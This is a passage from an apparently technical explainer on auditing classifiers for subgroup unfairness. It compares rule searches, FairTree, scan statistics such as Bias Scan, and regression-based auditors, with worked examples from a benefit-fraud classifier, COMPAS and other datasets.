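Now add back the 100 carers, all of whom the classifier wrongly flags, and suppose they are spread evenly among the claimants who aren't young single parents.

| Rule | People | Rate | Effect size | SliceLine score (α = 0.95) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carer | 100 | 100% | 4.5 | 3.60 | +0.90 |
| Under 30 and single parent | 600 | 30% | 0.56 | 1.12 | +0.20 |
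| Single parent | 1,500 | 17.2% | 0.26 | 0.40 | +0.07 |
| Under 30 | 2,000 | 15.1% | 0.20 | 0.29 | +0.05 |

All three measures put these rules in the same order, yet the tools could give the office different answers:

- Slice Finder with a threshold of 0.2 returns single parents and then carers, because it sorts by number of conditions and then by size. It leaves out young single parents.
- SliceLine puts carers first with α = 0.95 and young single parents first with α = 0.92. Below about 0.88 it returns none of the four.
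- DivExplorer puts carers first if the minimum support is 1%. At 5% they disappear and young single parents come first, and at 10% only the two broad rules remain.

An operator who knew the data could choose settings that hide either group. An auditor should fix the settings before the search or report results for several.

### Trees that split the data

A decision tree finds groups without searching the lattice. It splits everyone in two by the attribute that best separates high error from low, then splits each part again, and stops when no further split is worthwhile. Each final part is a group, and the splits that lead to it form its rule.

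Von Zahn, Hinz and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Locating disparities in machine learning*, use such recursive splitting in a method called Automatic Location of Disparities, which produces an audit report with groups such as women over 60. Their code lets the auditor choose the fairness criterion (for example, statistical parity or equalized odds), the number of trees, the significance level and how many groups to report.

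Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, borrows a method from psychometrics, where researchers check whether an exam question is harder for some test takers than for others of equal ability. The method tests whether the model's errors stay stable as an attribute changes. To test age, it sorts people by age and keeps a running total of how far each person's error R is from the average error R̄:

W(k) = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (Rᵢ − R̄) / (σ√n),

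where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and n is the number of people. If age makes no difference, the total wanders around zero. If its largest distance from zero exceeds 1.358, the result is significant at the 5% level when only one attribute is tested, and the point where it peaks is the place to split.

Among the 10,000 honest claimants, the classifier flags 302 of the 2,000 under-30s, which is 102 more than the average rate would give. Since σ is 0.3 and √n is 100, the total peaks at 102/30 = 3.4 at age 30, and nobody had to define an age band beforehand to find this. Family status gives a slightly higher value, 3.6, so the tree splits off single parents first. It then tests age among them, where the value is 5.2, and isolates the 600.

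FairTree runs a second test on the squared errors to separate bias from variance. A program that grades essays is biased against non-native speakers if it marks them half a point too low on average. If it marks some of them too high and others too low, the average may be right but the grades are unreliable. Debelak suggests that bias may require a change in training, and high variance more data on the group. The distinction is less useful when each prediction is either right or wrong, because a group with error rate p then has a variance of p(1 − p). Young single parents would therefore show a shift in both error rate and variance.

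### FairTree against its rivals

Debelak compared this "fluctuation" test with SliceLine and with a permutation test, which shuffles people between groups thousands of times to see what differences chance produces. The simulated datasets had 500 to 800 records. The table shows how often each method identified all the attributes that affected the errors.

| Simulated situation | Fluctuation test | Permutation test | SliceLine (α = 0.90) |
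|---|---|---|---|
| One cause among six attributes | 99% | 18% | 40% |
| Two causes | 97% | 99% | 72% |
| Errors change at a certain age | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| Two of eight categories affected | 94% | 66% | 0% |
| One combination affected | 100% | 52% | 49% |
| Cause correlated with another attribute | 66% | 48% | 38% |
| Affected minority of 10% | 93% | 86% | 5% |

SliceLine detected nothing in any simulation with α = 0.60. With α = 0.90, it flagged an attribute in 94% of the 100-record datasets with no real effect, while the fluctuation test did so in 2%.

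The comparison is somewhat unfair to SliceLine because Debelak treats α as a detection threshold, when it is a weight in a score that was never meant as a significance test. For a group that makes up half the data, α = 0.60 gives a positive score only if the group's error is at least 1.67 times the average. The largest effect in the basic simulations, which used two equal groups, raised a group's error by only about a fifth. With α = 0.90, the group needs only 1.11 times the average error, which is easy to reach by chance among 100 records. The simulations do establish that a positive SliceLine score is not proof of a disparity.

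Debelak also trained a model to predict income from the Adult data, then added a constant error to its predictions for everyone under 25 and random noise to those for people who worked more than 55 hours a week. Both versions of FairTree detected these planted faults and a natural difference by education, and neither flagged a column of random values. The permutation test correctly labelled the constant error as bias and the noise as variance, while the fluctuation test labelled each fault as both. But the fluctuation test took 22 milliseconds, and the permutation test took 26 seconds.

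When Debelak grouped ages and working hours into intervals of ten, FairTree put the age break at 35 instead of 25. SliceLine missed both planted faults and returned "male." That result may still have been right, because Chung and colleagues also found higher losses for men with their own model on census data.

None of these simulations tests one weakness of trees. In the fairness gerrymandering example, only the combinations of race and sex differ, so a tree that tests one attribute at a time has no basis for its first split. A lattice search would find the affected groups once it reached rules with two conditions. FairTree did detect the single affected combination in the simulations, but there the harm to one group of boys also raised the average error for all boys.

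### Comparing a rule with and without its sensitive part

All these methods compare a group with everyone or with everyone else, while discriminatory association rules make a narrower comparison. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, divide a rule into a sensitive part, such as race, and a part that may legitimately affect the decision, such as education. The rule's confidence is the share of the people it covers who get a certain decision. The selective lift is this confidence minus the confidence for people who meet the legitimate conditions but not the sensitive ones.

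In their example, a model predicts a low income for 90% of black people with a master's degree and for 40% of other people with one, so the selective lift is 50 points. For the benefit office, with age as the sensitive part, the selective lift is the difference between the rates for younger and older single parents, 30% − 8.7% = 21.3 points.

Lenders and colleagues search separately for each combination of race and sex, so that large groups don't crowd out small ones. They keep only rules with a support of at least 1%, a confidence of at least 85% and a statistically significant lift. They also require that the decision be the less common one in the comparison group. A rule describing the young single parents would fail the confidence threshold, because the classifier flags only 30% of them. That threshold suits decisions that most of the group receives, so an auditor of rare decisions would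 have to lower it considerably.

One of the rules they found covered black women aged 30 to 39 in management, for whom the model tended to predict a low income. They then compared individual women with the ten most similar white men. Most of the men compared with one woman earned a high income, but many worked longer hours or had more education. The men compared with another woman had the same education and hours as she did, which made the prediction much harder to justify. The same rule covers both women, so an auditor who finds a rule still has to look at individual cases.

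### Groups that fare badly in rankings

Some systems rank people instead of classifying them. Pastor and colleagues search a ranking by assigning a value to each position and comparing a group's average value with the average for everyone. If a university admits the top 100 applicants, positions 1 to 100 get a value of 1 and the rest get 0, so a group's average is its admission rate.

They tried this on 21,791 American law students, ranked by first-year grades as if for internships. They assumed that the value of a position falls slowly down the ranking, in proportion to the position raised to the power −0.1. Black men with low entrance exam scores did worst, at 0.028 (about 7%) below the average value. White women with high exam scores and high earlier grades did best. In a related analysis of the grades themselves, race accounted for most of the worst-off group's gap, as measured by Shapley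 values.

Like statistical parity, this measure doesn't use a true outcome, so it shows who benefits from a ranking but not whether the ranking puts people in the wrong order. Here the ranking reproduces the students' actual grades, so the gap must come from whatever produced the grades.

### Where rule search breaks down

The position of the cut points can hide a group. Suppose the young single parents are spread evenly over ages 20 to 29, and the office uses the age bands 20–24 and 25–34. Half of them fall into the first band, where the rate for single parents is still 30%. The other half share the second band with 300 single parents in their early thirties, and the rate there is 19%. If the minimum support is 5%, the first group is too small, so the search returns only the second. Pastor and colleagues prove that when a band is divided, at least one part always has a divergence at least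 as large as the whole band's, but that part may be too small to meet the minimum. FairTree avoids age bands, though it needs two splits to isolate a group in the middle of the range, such as people aged 40 to 45.

Overlapping rules cause the opposite problem, because one group can appear many times. Three of Slice Finder's top five results on census data were married people (14,065 members), husbands (12,463) and wives (1,406). Adding up their sizes would count almost everyone twice. DivExplorer can remove a rule if dropping one of its conditions barely changes the divergence. A tree never returns overlapping groups, but its groups can be small and take many conditions to describe. After splitting off married people, Chung and colleagues' tree needed four or more conditions to describe each of its other groups, two of which had only seven and five members.

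When attributes are correlated, it is hard to tell which one matters. In one of Debelak's simulations, boys mostly chose one essay topic and girls another, and the model penalised one topic regardless of gender. The fluctuation test always detected a problem but attributed it correctly only 66% of the time. Shapley values don't solve this, because they split the credit equally between two perfectly correlated conditions. If nearly all young single parents also receive a childcare supplement, the rules "under 30 and single parent" and "under 30 and receives the supplement" will score almost the same, and small random differences will decide which ranks first.

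Some groups can't be described by a short rule. Suppose the office records six warning signs, such as a recent move or a new bank account, and each applies independently to half of the honest claimants. The classifier wrongly flags 20% of those with at least four signs and about 5% of everyone else. The badly treated group contains 34% of honest claimants, but describing it exactly takes 15 rules of four conditions each, and each rule covers only 6% of them. With α = 0.95, 20 different rules of three signs each would tie for SliceLine's highest score. An auditor who asked for the top four rules would see an arbitrary selection, and might conclude that a recent move and a new bank account were the problem, when any four of the six signs lead to the higher error rate.

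## Scan statistics that find the group with the strongest evidence of bias

The rule searches described so far need settings, such as a weight on size or a minimum support, and changing them can change which group ranks first. Scan statistics instead rank groups by the strength of the evidence against the assumption that nothing is wrong. Epidemiologists use them to look for disease outbreaks. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) adapts scan statistics to classifiers that predict probabilities, in a method called Bias Scan.

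Bias Scan looks for a group whose predicted probabilities don't match its outcomes, which is a failure of calibration. A group may include several values of each attribute, such as "widowed or single parent, in the northern or eastern district", whereas a rule allows only one value per attribute. With the benefit office's three age bands, three kinds of family status, two sexes and four districts, there are 7 × 7 × 3 × 15 = 2,205 such groups, compared with 239 rules. Four attributes with five values each give almost a million groups.

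### Scoring the evidence

The null hypothesis is that every predicted probability pᵢ is right. The alternative is that the true odds for members of a group S are q times the predicted odds,

q × pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ),

while the predictions are right for everyone else. If q is below 1, the classifier overestimates the group's risk, and if q is above 1, it underestimates it. The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the observed outcomes are under the alternative than under the null, with q chosen to make the ratio as large as possible. With yᵢ = 1 for a positive outcome and 0 otherwise,

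score(S) = max over q of { log q × Σ yᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ) },

where both sums run over the members of S.

Suppose a classifier gives each of 600 claimants a 30% risk of fraud, and 60 of them turn out to be fraudulent. (These aren't the 600 honest young single parents, because Bias Scan needs people with both outcomes.) The predicted odds are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and the observed odds are 60/540 = 0.11, so the best q is 0.26. The score is

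60 × log 0.26 − 600 × log(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.26) ≈ −81 + 151 = 70.

If the classifier overestimates this group's risk, the outcomes are therefore more than 10³⁰ times as probable as they would be if its predictions were right. A group of 60 with 6 fraudulent claims has the same q but scores only 7. A group of 100,000 with a predicted risk of 30% and an actual rate of 28.3% also scores about 70, so a high score can come from a trivial error in a very large group.

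*Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets* (2021) describes a variant called AutoStrat, which compares each group with the overall average instead of with individual predictions. If we treat a wrong flag as the outcome, we can use it to score groups among the 10,000 honest claimants, whose average rate is 10%:

| Group | People | False positive rate | AutoStrat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carers | 100 | 100% | 230 |
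| Young single parents | 600 | 30% | 92 |
| Single parents | 1,500 | 17.2% | 37 |
| Under 30 | 2,000 | 15.1% | 25 |

Young single parents score far higher than either of the broader groups that contain them, and the auditor did not have to choose a weight for group size. For small gaps, the score is roughly proportional to the number of people times the square of the gap. It therefore ranks groups in much the same order as the noise correction discussed earlier, the gap times the square root of the group's size, which also put carers first.

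### Searching one attribute at a time

An attribute with 20 values has over a million sets of values, but the program needs to check only a few of them. For any fixed q, each person adds a fixed amount to the score, so the program can add up these amounts for each value of the attribute and keep the values with a positive total.

Suppose four districts have 500 claimants each, all with a predicted fraud risk of 20%, and the numbers of fraudulent claims are 50, 60, 95 and 110. Because the predictions are the same everywhere, a district raises the score only if its fraud rate is below some cutoff, which depends on q. The best set must therefore consist of the districts with the lowest rates. The program sorts the districts and checks four sets instead of 15:

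| Districts included | Observed fraud rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10.0% | 18 |
| Lowest two | 11.0% | 29 |
| Lowest three | 13.7% | 21 |
| All four | 15.8% | 12 |

When predictions differ from person to person, each district has a positive total over some range of q. Boxer and colleagues explain that the set of districts worth including changes only at the ends of these ranges, so the program can sort those ends. For an attribute with k values, it then checks at most 2k − 1 sets, or 39 when k is 20.

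To search several attributes, the program starts from a group, picks an attribute at random and finds the set of its values that gives the highest score while holding the other attributes fixed. It repeats this with the other attributes until no change to a single attribute raises the score. It then starts again from a random group, often hundreds of times, and returns the highest-scoring group it found.

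Random starts matter in the fairness gerrymandering example, where the classifier gives positive decisions only to black men and white women. A search that starts from everyone stops immediately, because neither sex and neither race has a higher rate of positive decisions than the other. A search that starts from men finds black men at the next step. Eight of the nine possible starting groups lead to black men or white women.

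Each step provably finds the best set of values for one attribute, but the whole search may miss the highest-scoring group, since reaching it could require changing two attributes at once. Boxer and colleagues cite a proof that a similar scan comes close to the best group with high probability if it restarts often enough. This guarantee is weaker than SliceLine's because an auditor can't tell from a particular run whether a higher-scoring group exists.

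If the office records age in years, the search can combine ages 20 to 29 without anyone defining that band beforehand. But it can also leave out age 24 just because the results for that age differed by chance. To discourage this, both methods can penalize complicated groups. Neither method can describe "at least four of the six warning signs" as a single group.

### Testing the winner on simulated data

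Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will look biased against some group by chance. To find out how high scores can get by chance, Zhang and Neill simulate outcomes from the predicted probabilities, so that a person with a 30% risk has a positive outcome in about 30% of simulations. They rerun the whole search on each simulated dataset and record the highest score. The real result is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 95% of these scores. Because every simulated search covers the same groups as the real one, the test accounts for the number of groups searched. This is the main reply to Kearns and colleagues' objection that scanning so many groups overfits.

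The scan can still exaggerate the size of the bias. Zhang and Neill ran it on half of each of several datasets, including credit and income records, and checked the significant groups in the other half. The bias there was in the same direction but smaller.

They also compared the scan with the lasso, a form of regression that can pick out a few attribute combinations that predict a classifier's errors. To test both methods, they multiplied the odds of a positive outcome by about 4.5 for only 100 people. The lasso detected the problem more often when these people all shared one combination of two or three values. When the people were spread across several related combinations, the scan detected it about 60% of the time and the lasso about 25%. In one such test, with eight related combinations, the scan found 75% of the affected people on average, compared with 35% for the lasso. A scan is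 therefore most useful when many groups have the same problem and each is too small to be noticed alone.

Bias in a small subgroup can have large effects on decisions. In a dataset on loan delinquency, Zhang and Neill found that a model predicted a 90% risk of delinquency for 825 borrowers with a history of late payments, but only 79% of them became delinquent. These borrowers were only 1.7% of the total but made up 470 of the 496 borrowers the model ranked in the riskiest 1%. Correcting their predicted odds reduced that number from 470 to 286.

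### Comparing a subgroup with its counterpart

Bias Scan compares a group's predictions with its own outcomes, so it can't show whether the classifier treats black women worse than similar women who aren't black. Boxer and colleagues' Conditional Bias Scan makes that comparison. It uses the matching described earlier to estimate an expected result for each member of a protected class, then searches within the class for the subgroup whose results depart most strongly from the expected ones.

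By changing what it compares, an auditor can test several definitions of fairness:

| What the scan compares | Among people with the same | Related criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | true outcome | equal average scores |
| Decision | true outcome | equalized odds |
| True outcome | predicted probability | calibration within groups |
| True outcome | decision | predictive value parity |

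Researchers call the criteria in the first two rows separation and those in the last two sufficiency. Three of the scans use the formula from Bias Scan, with the matched expectation in place of the prediction. The scan of predicted probabilities uses a version of that formula for continuous values.

For the benefit office, an auditor could make people under 30 the protected class and scan for raised false positive rates. Older single parents have a rate of 8.7%, which would give about 52 wrong flags among the 600 young single parents. The actual number is 180, which gives q = 4.5 and a score of 111. If the auditor instead chose sex as the protected attribute and the classifier treated men and women alike, the scan would find nothing. Boxer and colleagues treat every recorded attribute value as the protected class in turn, so that they don't depend on one choice. But each run has a 5% chance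 of a false alarm, so an auditor who does dozens should expect a few.

They test significance by shuffling class membership among the people in the data, repeating the scan and comparing the highest scores. A single scan of the COMPAS data takes about 90 seconds, so 1,000 shuffles would take about 25 hours on one machine. They warn that poor estimates of the expected rates can hide real bias. Poor estimates could also produce false alarms, because people in a shuffled class have many close matches outside it, which people in the real class may lack.

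One of their COMPAS results shows how much a score can depend on poor matches. The scan compared seven Native American men aged 25 or over, one of whom reoffended, with two Native American women of that age, both of whom reoffended. The score was 31.2. For a group of seven to score that high, the model's expected reoffending rate for the men must have been above 99%, and two women are hardly enough to establish such a rate. An auditor should check the size of the comparison group before relying on a score.

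### Tests with planted bias

Boxer and colleagues tested their method on 100 datasets that combined the attributes of real COMPAS defendants with simulated outcomes and predictions. In each dataset, they planted a bias in a random subgroup of a protected class. They then measured the overlap between the planted group and the group each method found, dividing the number of people in both groups by the number in at least one.

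All four versions of the scan located the planted group more accurately than either GerryFair (the auditing program of Kearns and colleagues) or Multiaccuracy Boost, which corrects predictions while auditing them. Separation scans did best when the planted bias changed the predictions, and sufficiency scans when it changed the outcomes. The other two programs did about as well as the scan when the bias affected the whole protected class, so the scan's advantage was in finding smaller groups.

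The comparison favours the scan somewhat. The planted groups were always defined by a set of values for each attribute, which is the form the scan searches for, and the scan was given the affected class. Boxer and colleagues removed everyone outside that class from the other two programs' results before scoring them, but neither program was designed to search within one class.

The tests also showed that separation scans can flag a difference in outcomes as bias. They returned a subgroup with a higher true risk even when the classifier predicted that risk correctly, because a calibrated score can still give a riskier group more false positives, as in the earlier example. A lower true risk can hide bias in the same way. In one test, the separation scans found almost none of the planted group when its true risk was much lower than its counterpart's. The sufficiency scan of predicted probabilities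 was accurate in both situations, although very noisy predictions made it less reliable.

### What the scans found in COMPAS

Both teams analysed 6,172 defendants from the ProPublica data, in which the outcome is a new arrest within two years. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Zhang and Neill first converted the scores into probabilities, then ran Bias Scan. The scores were most misleading for people with long criminal records and people with none. After adjusting the predictions for prior offences, they ran the scan again and found two more groups.

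| Group | People | Predicted reoffending | Observed reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than five prior offences | 1,215 | 60% | 72% |
| No prior offences | 2,085 | 38% | 29% |
| Men under 25 | 1,101 | 50% | 60% |
| Women arrested for misdemeanours, with scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 | 202 | 38% | 21% |

The result for women is the least convincing. There is no obvious reason why COMPAS would overestimate their risk at scores of 3 and 6 but not at 4 and 5, and the p-value was 0.035, compared with less than 0.005 for the young men. The overestimation may be real even if chance partly determined which scores were identified.

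Zhang and Neill found no significant bias by race. This doesn't contradict ProPublica, because they tested calibration while ProPublica compared error rates. Conditional Bias Scan can test both. Boxer and colleagues counted scores of 5 or more as high risk and found these significant disparities, among others:

| Group | Comparison group | Measure | Group's rate | Comparison rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
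| Black men | Other men | False positive rate | 44% | 19% |
| Under 25, arrested for felonies | 25 or over, arrested for felonies | False positive rate | 55% | 29% |
| Men 25 or over with up to five priors, labelled high-risk | Men under 25 with up to five priors, labelled high-risk | Reoffending | 52% | 67% |

The sufficiency scans found no significant bias against black defendants. The results therefore support both sides of the dispute over race, because COMPAS makes far more false positives for black defendants, but its scores are about as well calibrated for them as for others.

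The new finding about race is that the evidence of unequal false positive rates is strongest for black men. Their gap of 25 points isn't much larger than the 22 points for all black defendants (42% compared with 20%), because men make up most of that group. The published figures imply a gap of very roughly 12 points among women. The 19% rate for other men isn't adjusted for differences in age, charge and prior offences. By the score formula, the matched rate was probably about 25%, which suggests that these differences explain part of the gap for men.

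The findings about age are newer. Under-25s reoffend more often than older people (56% compared with 46%), so a calibrated score should give them more false positives. But both scans suggest that COMPAS doesn't raise young men's scores enough. As a result, a high score overstates the risk of an older man with few prior offences relative to that of a younger one. This pattern doesn't appear when an auditor compares the two age groups as a whole.

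All these results rely on arrests to measure reoffending. If the police arrest black people more often for the same conduct, a score that predicts arrests equally well for everyone would still overstate how often black defendants reoffend.

### Scanning every column

Several of the COMPAS groups depend on prior offences, which are not a protected attribute. *Beyond Protected Attributes* argues for including such columns. It compares several scan methods on three datasets, first with only protected attributes and then with all columns. In a dataset of university students, those with a heavy course load who didn't come from the most prosperous tenth of UK regions were 2.3 times as likely to fail or withdraw. Being from Ireland or Wales reduced this risk by 37%. A search limited to gender and disability might have missed this pattern. However, the pattern is in the students' results, so it doesn't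 show that anyone treated them unfairly.

### When biased training data becomes detectable

A classifier can learn a bias from its training data. In *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues worked out how strong such a bias must be before Bias Scan can detect it. They assume that the training data exaggerate one group's odds of a positive outcome by a factor Δ. If the true risk is 30% and Δ is 2, the risk in the training data is 46%. A classifier that learns the data perfectly will predict 46%, and Bias Scan will find q = 1/2 when given the true outcomes.

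With a true risk p, each member of the group adds on average

log(Δp + 1 − p) − p log Δ

to the score, or 0.054 in this example. Ravishankar and colleagues also prove that if there is no bias, the highest score in a large dataset has at most a 5% chance of exceeding

0.202M + 0.86√M,

where M is the number of different combinations of attribute values in the data. The benefit office has 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 72 combinations, so the threshold is about 22. With Δ = 2, the group's expected score reaches it at about 400 people, and with Δ = 1.5, at about 1,200.

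The threshold doesn't rise as the auditor tests more people, so with enough data the scan will detect any Δ above 1. The threshold is stricter than necessary because the proof allows for every collection of combinations, including many that the scan never considers. In Zhang and Neill's simulations, a score of only 16 was significant for the women in the COMPAS data.

Ravishankar and colleagues tested the theory by training models on COMPAS data in which they had exaggerated reoffending among all women or only among white women. When the bias affected all women, the scan recovered the group almost perfectly once Δ was well above the predicted threshold. When it affected only white women, the overlap between the planted and detected groups was about 0.9 with a random forest, but with logistic regression it never rose much above 0.4, even for a large Δ. The logistic regression had no term for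 the combination of race and sex, so it learned separate, smaller biases against all women and against all white people. Adding the missing term solved the problem.

Ravishankar and colleagues also studied 760,489 stops in which New York police suspected someone of carrying a weapon. Only 4.8% of the stops had at least a 10% estimated chance of finding a weapon, but these accounted for 46% of the weapons found. The team treated these stops as a less biased sample and trained models to predict whether a stopped person was black, adding different proportions of the other stops to the training data. The scan detected the same group, people under 70 outside the Bronx, even when only 10% of the other stops were added. In that group, the odds that a stopped person was black were 2.7 times as high in the full data as in the less biased sample. But nobody knew which groups were truly affected, and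 the team assumed that the scan had found the right one.

In both experiments, the outcomes used for the audit came from a less biased source than the training data. An auditor often has no such source. If a benefit office investigates young single parents more often than other claimants, it will detect a larger share of the fraud in that group, and a classifier trained on its records will predict a higher risk for them. If the audit uses the same records, the inflated predictions will match the inflated outcomes and Bias Scan will not detect the bias.

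## Treating the search as a learning or optimisation problem

A points system can define a group such as "people with at least four of the six warning signs" by giving one point for each sign and including everyone with four or more points. Neither a single rule nor a scan can describe these people as one group. A group made up of everyone whose weighted sum of attributes passes a cutoff is called a half-space. Many machine learning programs fit formulas of this form to data, and Kearns and colleagues showed how an auditor can use these programs to find badly treated groups.

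### Turning unfairness into a sum over people

The score that Kearns and colleagues use, share times disparity, is a simple sum over people, as noted earlier. To see this for false positives, let F be the false positive rate for all honest people, and let g(x) be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. Multiplying out the score gives

Pr(g, y = 0) × |Pr(h = 1 | g, y = 0) − F|

= |Pr(h = 1, g, y = 0) − F × Pr(g, y = 0)|

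= Pr(y = 0) × |E[g(x)(h − F) | y = 0]|.

The last line is an average over honest people, multiplied by the fraction of the population who are honest. In the sum behind that average, each member the classifier flags adds 1 − F, each member it does not flag subtracts F, and nonmembers add nothing. In the benefit office F is 0.1, so the young single parents contribute 180 × 0.9 − 420 × 0.1 = 120. Dividing by the 10,000 honest claimants gives 0.012, the same score as before.

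To find the worst group, the auditor therefore has to use only the protected attributes to choose whom to include so that this sum is as large as possible. This is a cost-sensitive classification problem, in which each person has a cost for the label 1 and a cost for the label 0, and a program searches a class of formulas for the one whose labels have the lowest total cost. Here the label 1 means "in the group". Including a wrongly flagged claimant has a cost of −0.9, including an unflagged honest one has a cost of 0.1, and all other costs are zero. Reversing the signs of the costs gives the search for groups with unusually low rates.

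The costs are necessary because wrong flags are rare. Without them, a program that maximised accuracy in predicting the classifier's decisions would predict that the classifier flags nobody, which is right for 90% of honest claimants. Predicting that it flags exactly the young single parents is right for only 87.6%. With the costs above, each wrong flag counts nine times as much as each unflagged claimant, so predicting that the classifier flags the young single parents scores better than predicting that it flags nobody.

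### Regression as the searcher

Finding the formula with the lowest cost is often too slow, so Kearns and colleagues use linear regression as a substitute. An audit then takes four steps:

1. Take the honest people in the audit sample and subtract F from each decision, which gives 0.9 for a flag and −0.1 otherwise.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts these numbers from the protected attributes.
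3. Put everyone with a prediction above zero into the group. These are the people whose predicted false positive rate is above average.
4. Count the group's actual share and false positive rate, and compare its score with the tolerance γ.

This works well for the six warning signs. The predicted rate rises steadily with the number of signs and equals the average at three, so the group is everyone with at least four. In a real sample, chance would also put some people with exactly three signs in the group.

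Regression does much worse with the young single parents. If it uses only two columns, one for being under 30 and one for being a single parent, it predicts these rates:

| Honest claimants | Number | Actual rate | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young single parents | 600 | 30% | 20.2% |
| Older single parents | 900 | 8.7% | 15.2% |
| Other young people | 1,400 | 8.7% | 12.9% |
| Everyone else | 7,100 | 8.7% | 7.9% |

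The first three predictions are above 10%, so the audit returns all 2,900 people with those predictions. Their actual rate is 13.1% and their score is 0.009. The classifier would pass with a tolerance of 0.01, even though the 600 young single parents score 0.012 and a half-space can describe them exactly (one point for each attribute, with a cutoff of two).

An auditor can avoid this mistake by trying every cutoff on the predicted rate, because any cutoff between 15.2% and 20.2% isolates the 600. Trying every cutoff doesn't help with the fairness gerrymandering example, in which the classifier gives positive decisions only to black men and white women. Neither race nor sex predicts the decision by itself, so every coefficient is zero and the regression finds no group. The auditor would have to add a column for the combination of race and sex, or use a different searcher.

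### Why auditing is as hard as learning

Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. An agnostic learner looks for the best predictor in a class without assuming that any predictor in the class is good. A weak agnostic learner only has to beat a coin toss. If some predictor in the class has an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε, the learner must return one with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε′, where ε′ may be smaller than ε.

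The link is easiest to see for statistical parity, with a classifier that gives positive decisions to exactly half the population. Suppose we use a group to predict the decisions, guessing "positive" for members and "negative" for everyone else. From a formula that Hsu and colleagues derive, it follows that

accuracy = 1/2 + 2 × share × (group's rate − 1/2).

In the gerrymandering example, black men are a quarter of the population and all get positive decisions, so the accuracy is 1/2 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 75%. The prediction is wrong only for white women.

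To audit a classifier with a learning program, we give the program the protected attributes as inputs and the classifier's decisions as labels. If some group has a large score, that group or its complement predicts the decisions better than chance. The program must therefore return a predictor that also beats chance, and by the formula, the group this predictor describes has a substantial score too.

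An auditing method can also be used to solve a learning problem. If half the labels are positive, we can treat them as a classifier's decisions and audit them. If some predictor in the class beats chance, the group it describes has a high score, so the audit must return an unfairly treated group. That group or its complement then predicts the labels better than chance. Kearns and colleagues prove both directions with somewhat looser constants, and extend them to false positives by applying the argument only to people whose true outcome is negative.

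The equivalence holds separately for each population, so a program that learns well on a particular dataset will also audit well there. But auditing is also as hard as learning in the worst case. For conjunctions and half-spaces, under standard assumptions, there are populations that no algorithm can audit in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size).

This rules out a program that is fast on every dataset and never misses a group. An auditor can still check all 59,048 groups that ten yes/no attributes can describe, or get good results with a heuristic. In practice, a reported group deserves more trust than an empty result from a heuristic. Anyone can check the group's false positive rate by counting, but an empty result could mean either that the classifier is fair or that the search failed.

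### Audits of real data, and training against the auditor

Kearns and colleagues tested the regression auditor on the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes 1,994 American communities. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. They treated 18 attributes as protected, mostly about race, such as the racial make-up of the residents and of the police force. A linear classifier trained only for accuracy was wrong about 12% of communities, and the auditor found a group with a score of about 0.025. For example, a group with a share of 10% and a gap of 25 percentage points would have this score.

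They then used the auditor to train fairer classifiers. In each round, the auditor looks for the group that the classifiers so far have treated worst on average, and a learner trains a new classifier with a penalty for unfairness to the groups already found. The final system picks one of these classifiers at random for each decision. On this dataset, most runs had largely settled after 6,000 rounds. Removing all the unfairness that the auditor could find raised the error rate from 12% to about 21%, compared with 30% for always predicting low crime. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) reports a better compromise, which reduced the unfairness score from 0.026 to below 0.005 while raising the error rate only to 16%.

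Because the regression auditor can miss groups, the follow-up also checked the results by brute force. This was feasible with just two protected attributes, the percentages of white and black residents, which gave a grid of 400 half-spaces. For the classifier trained only for accuracy, 61% of these groups had a score above 0.02. The communities it most often wrongly predicted to be violent had many white and few black residents. After 1,301 rounds, no group on the grid had a score above 0.0028, so the training had reduced unfairness well beyond the groups it had penalised. But this is weak evidence about the full audit, because an equally fine grid over 18 attributes would contain more than 10²³ groups.

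The follow-up tested on four datasets whether training for equal rates on one attribute at a time was enough. On three of them, this left clearly more subgroup unfairness than training against the auditor did. On the fourth, a dataset of law students, the two methods did about equally well. Having only four protected attributes does not by itself explain that result, because the Adult income data had three and showed a large difference. On the smallest dataset, of 396 school students, training against the auditor reduced the unfairness score to zero and raised the error by 2 points. Equalising single attributes got the score no lower than 0.002 and raised the error by more than 3 points.

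These results call for caution for two reasons. On the Adult data, the training hadn't settled after about 180,000 rounds, probably because regression is an imperfect search method. Kearns and colleagues also measured fairness on the same records they used for training, so the classifiers might treat new people less fairly than the people in those records.

### What well-behaved data make possible

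The hardness result concerns the worst possible population, and real populations may be easier. For attributes that follow independent normal distributions, Hsu and colleagues found an algorithm that searches homogeneous half-spaces, whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. For any fixed error ε, it finds a group whose gap is within 2ε of the largest, in time polynomial in the number of attributes. The exponent grows as ε shrinks, so high precision quickly becomes impractical.

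This algorithm wouldn't help the benefit office. Every homogeneous half-space contains exactly half of a Gaussian population, so none could be a group that makes up 6% of it. Also, being a single parent is a yes/no attribute, which can't follow a Gaussian distribution.

Hsu and colleagues prove that auditing for half-spaces with a boundary anywhere is hard, even with Gaussian attributes. The proof assumes that Learning With Errors is hard, an assumption also used in cryptography. The problem is to distinguish noisy equations built around a secret list of numbers from pure noise. They turn the equations into a classifier that divides the population into thin parallel stripes and gives positive decisions in every other stripe, up to some noise. An auditor who knew the direction of the stripes could find a half-space with too many or too few positive decisions, but to anyone else the decisions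 look random. An efficient audit that could distinguish this classifier from a perfectly fair one would therefore also solve Learning With Errors.

Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a group whose score is at least 1/n^c of the worst group's, where n is the number of attributes and c is any fixed positive constant. The same limit applies to algorithms that only have to report whether an unfairly treated group exists.

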